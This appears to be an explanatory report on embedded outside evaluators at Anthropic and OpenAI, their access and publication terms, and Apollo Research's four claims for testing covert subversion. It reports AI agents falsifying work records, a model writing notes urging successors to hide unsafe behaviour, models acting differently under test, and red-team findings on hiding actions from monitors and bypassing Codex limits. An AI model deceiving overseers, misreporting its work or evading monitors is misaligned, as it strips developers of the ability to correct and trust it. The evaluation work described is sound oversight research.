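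Anthropic and OpenAI both mentioned the Accord when they announced their evaluators. Google DeepMind and Meta had worked with METR before the Accord existed. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* names both among the participants in the review for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and shared unpublished information on how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its secrets could appear in the public one. METR designed the exercise to be repeated, so Google and Meta could probably meet the Accord's wording by taking part again, without having evaluators work in their offices.

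### The argument over what evaluators may publish

In the second week of October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* summarises that report and adds that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks.

The companies were reasonably afraid of leaking trade secrets. METR works with both companies, and a detail that matters for safety can also be useful to a rival. If a new training method made a model much more persistent, for example, an evaluator would want to warn the public and a competitor would want to copy the method. On 14 October METR proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose their limits on access and any redactions.

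Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, which made these talks more delicate. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that somebody would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

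The dismissals may affect evaluators in much the same way whether or not OpenAI had good grounds for them. An engineer who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over outside contacts will be careful about what she tells an evaluator.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

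METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal, without revealing the information.

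CNA describes the same three kinds of information as entirely off limits to METR. The restriction hardly matters for customer data and lawyers' advice, but it matters more for architecture, because a model's design can affect how much of its reasoning people can read, as it reportedly does with OpenAI's Astra. If Anthropic adopted a similar design, METR would need to know about it to judge whether the company's monitors still worked.

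Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

1. Evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier.
2. Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. They can publicly challenge any redactions.
3. Evaluators have employee-like access and similar publication rights. METR was the only one in October.

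SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Some secrecy makes sense because details of such tests could help somebody build a weapon, but a right to redact dangerous details would be enough. A right to approve publication also lets a company suppress an unwelcome conclusion. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio broader rights after the review.

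Anthropic's partnership with the consultancy Accenture raises a different problem, because the two companies also do other business together. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

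Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic's fees. Its joint business with Anthropic is the greater worry, because Accenture has less reason to publish a damaging finding about a product it helps to sell. Non-profits avoid this conflict but need other funding. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money", and that evaluators need a viable way to pay for their work.

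### How far evaluators resemble bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. The comparison fits in one respect, because outsiders who are at a company every day can see how people there make decisions and do not have to rely on documents the company prepared for them.

METR has less power over Anthropic than a bank examiner has over a bank. The examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change, and the bank cannot choose or remove the examiner. Anthropic chose METR, and no law obliges it to keep the team or act on its findings.

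AI companies also have far fewer outside evaluators than large banks have examiners. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, points out that large banks get teams of resident examiners and rotating staff. He said six people with an employee's access also have to deal with as many documents as an employee does, and will spend most of their time keeping up. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports his point, because three people with six days on site had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. Krell still prefers the arrangement to having none.

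METR can tell the public what it found, an advantage over American bank examiners, whose reports are confidential. That matters because even examiners with legal powers do not always use them. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had found weaknesses at the bank but had not made it fix them quickly enough.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November, the day California sued it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes much of the announcement. The assessors have quite different jobs:

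- **Apollo Research** sends six people for four months to find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on agreement about its scope.
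- **Transluce**, a non-profit research laboratory, checks the quality and coverage of the tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour that OpenAI runs on its models after pretraining. Its work starts in early December and lasts six weeks.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, helps to monitor and debug training runs.

Goodfire is the least like an auditor, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

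Apollo can speak only to OpenAI employees whom the company has approved, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Apollo also needs what the agreement calls an attestation before it can publish what an employee said. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from system records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule prevents an employee's mistake from appearing as a fact in a safety report, but a request for confirmation may reveal which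 employee spoke to Apollo.

OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted from Apollo's reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. It has also promised not to withhold material from Apollo merely because it looks bad, though it may do so if sharing the material would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property (according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). But OpenAI decides whether a security risk exists, and Apollo cannot easily challenge a decision to withhold a document it has never seen.

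Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out how Transluce can dispute such decisions. It first complains to its contact at OpenAI, and can then go to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns directly with the committee, which will receive its complete, unredacted findings. This is the best part of OpenAI's terms, because it gives the committee a source of information other than the company's managers.

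The public will learn less. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish any results about it. An internal model of this kind caused most of the trouble in July.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | Apollo: covert subversion. METR: one large training run. Transluce: OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire: model internals during training |
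| Staff contact | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with alignment colleagues | Apollo: employees approved by OpenAI. Transluce: researchers who can provide context |
| Internal messages | Internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No access to Slack, the company's messaging system, according to an outside researcher |
| Publication | No approval needed. Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Apollo and Transluce reach their own conclusions. OpenAI can redact confidential information, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
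| Payment | In September Anthropic was discussing pilots that non-profits would fund themselves | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's September pledge | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027. METR: a first phase on a single run |

### Whether this is employee-like access

Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She asked people to imagine being an employee who has no Slack and can discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

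Slack is where an outside evaluator would be most likely to find what nobody thought to tell her. If she sees only the documents she requests, she has to know already what to ask for. Before the Hugging Face attack, one OpenAI team knew about the agents' messages but the incident leaders did not, and informal messages between staff are a natural place to discover a gap like that.

Korbak called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI, outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements to their access, and nobody could explain why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment. Both men are in dispute with OpenAI over their dismissal. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes similar criticisms, and discloses that its parent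 organisation is suing OpenAI. The assessors' published terms support these critics' point about access, whatever their motives.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it has a process for giving them company statements about things they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

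Even if all of that is true, it may still not amount to an employee's access. Anthropic agrees that there are no standards, but it had published broader terms a month earlier, so OpenAI could have offered more. Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four assessments would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Anthropic lists such checks among the purposes of embedded evaluation.

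Some of OpenAI's critics still welcome the agreements. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety rules, considers METR's assignment extremely narrow but the collaborations reasonable as a first step. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assignment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. OpenAI and Transluce intend to start a second assessment in early 2027, which should make it clearer whether this is a first step. It is supposed to include more models and information on how test results affect release decisions.

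Anthropic has come much closer to fulfilling its pledge, at least for six people from one organisation, METR. METR's continued access still depends only on Anthropic's promise, which is why Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators.

### What evaluators have found so far

Even short, narrow reviews have found problems. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic, pretending to be a malicious version of Claude that was trying to run without permission and avoid getting caught. METR reported in March that he found several new vulnerabilities in the systems that monitor Anthropic's agents.

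METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. An escort accompanied both on site, and the devices OpenAI lent them stayed in the building. They found the flaw that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from monitoring, as well as a possible way for Codex to bypass its security limits and act with all its user's permissions.

According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it, and the two groups could not independently disclose any redactions. Apollo and Transluce obtained better terms on this point in November, and can publicly explain how redactions affect their conclusions.

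That right also has limits. Readers of METR's redacted November estimate of Anthropic's pace know that important evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's account of what that evidence showed. METR therefore needs a reputation for independence at least as much as it needs access.

### Testing four claims about covert subversion

Apollo, an embedded evaluator at OpenAI, studies scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. For its assessment at OpenAI, Apollo asks only whether models ever try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms. A model would be doing this if it disabled its monitor or tampered with the next model's training data.

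Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently before it can safely keep developing frontier AI. The second and third columns below add what would support each claim and what an evaluator still could not know.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | A search of training tasks, rewards and written reasoning finds no case where undermining a safeguard earned a reward | Whether rewards for milder cheating taught the model a broader habit |
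| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | Skilled testers give the model a motive and an opportunity, and it does not take them | Whether the model recognised the tests, and how it would behave in rare situations |
| Models never attempted subversion in internal use | Complete records of internal use, which evaluators search with their own methods, contain no attempts | Anything that the records failed to capture |
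| OpenAI would detect subversive reasoning | Testers plant examples of such reasoning, and the monitors catch nearly all of them | Plans that a model never writes down, or that look unlike the planted examples |

OpenAI has published a finding that bears on the first claim. Partway through training, GPT-5.6 Sol started writing notes telling later versions of itself to hide mistakes and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News. Apollo will receive training code, data, reasoning and rewards, and can question versions of a model saved partway through training. With this access, it could look for when the notes first appeared and check whether the model earned higher rewards after leaving them, which an outsider with only the finished model could not do.

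On the second claim, clean test results can't rule out rare attempts at subversion. If a model makes no attempt in 3,000 independent tests, an evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below about one in 1,000. A company that gave the model a million tasks could still see up to about 1,000 attempts. This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does at work, but Apollo's earlier research with OpenAI found that models may behave differently when they know they are being tested.

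The third claim includes the word "never", so it is the hardest to support and the easiest to refute. OpenAI will give Apollo its monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, but this covers only what the monitors detected. The flaw that METR and Redwood found would have let an agent act without leaving anything to flag. In July some agents also falsified records of their work. To check whether the monitors missed anything, Apollo would therefore need unflagged records from more than one system.

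The fourth claim supports the second and third. A clean record of internal use is good evidence that models made no attempts only if monitors reliably catch subversive reasoning, since attempts could otherwise go unnoticed. Evaluators should therefore test the monitors before putting much weight on a lack of incidents.

The agreement limits Apollo to particular models and periods, so the choice of models could decide the result. An honest assessment of the research model behind most of the July attack could hardly support the second claim, and a favourable report on another model would not be evidence about the research model.

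Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step when it began, but has also said that the terms fall short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If that remains the scope, Apollo may be able to provide some evidence on the first claim for that part of the training, but not on whether OpenAI's models in general try to subvert the company's control.
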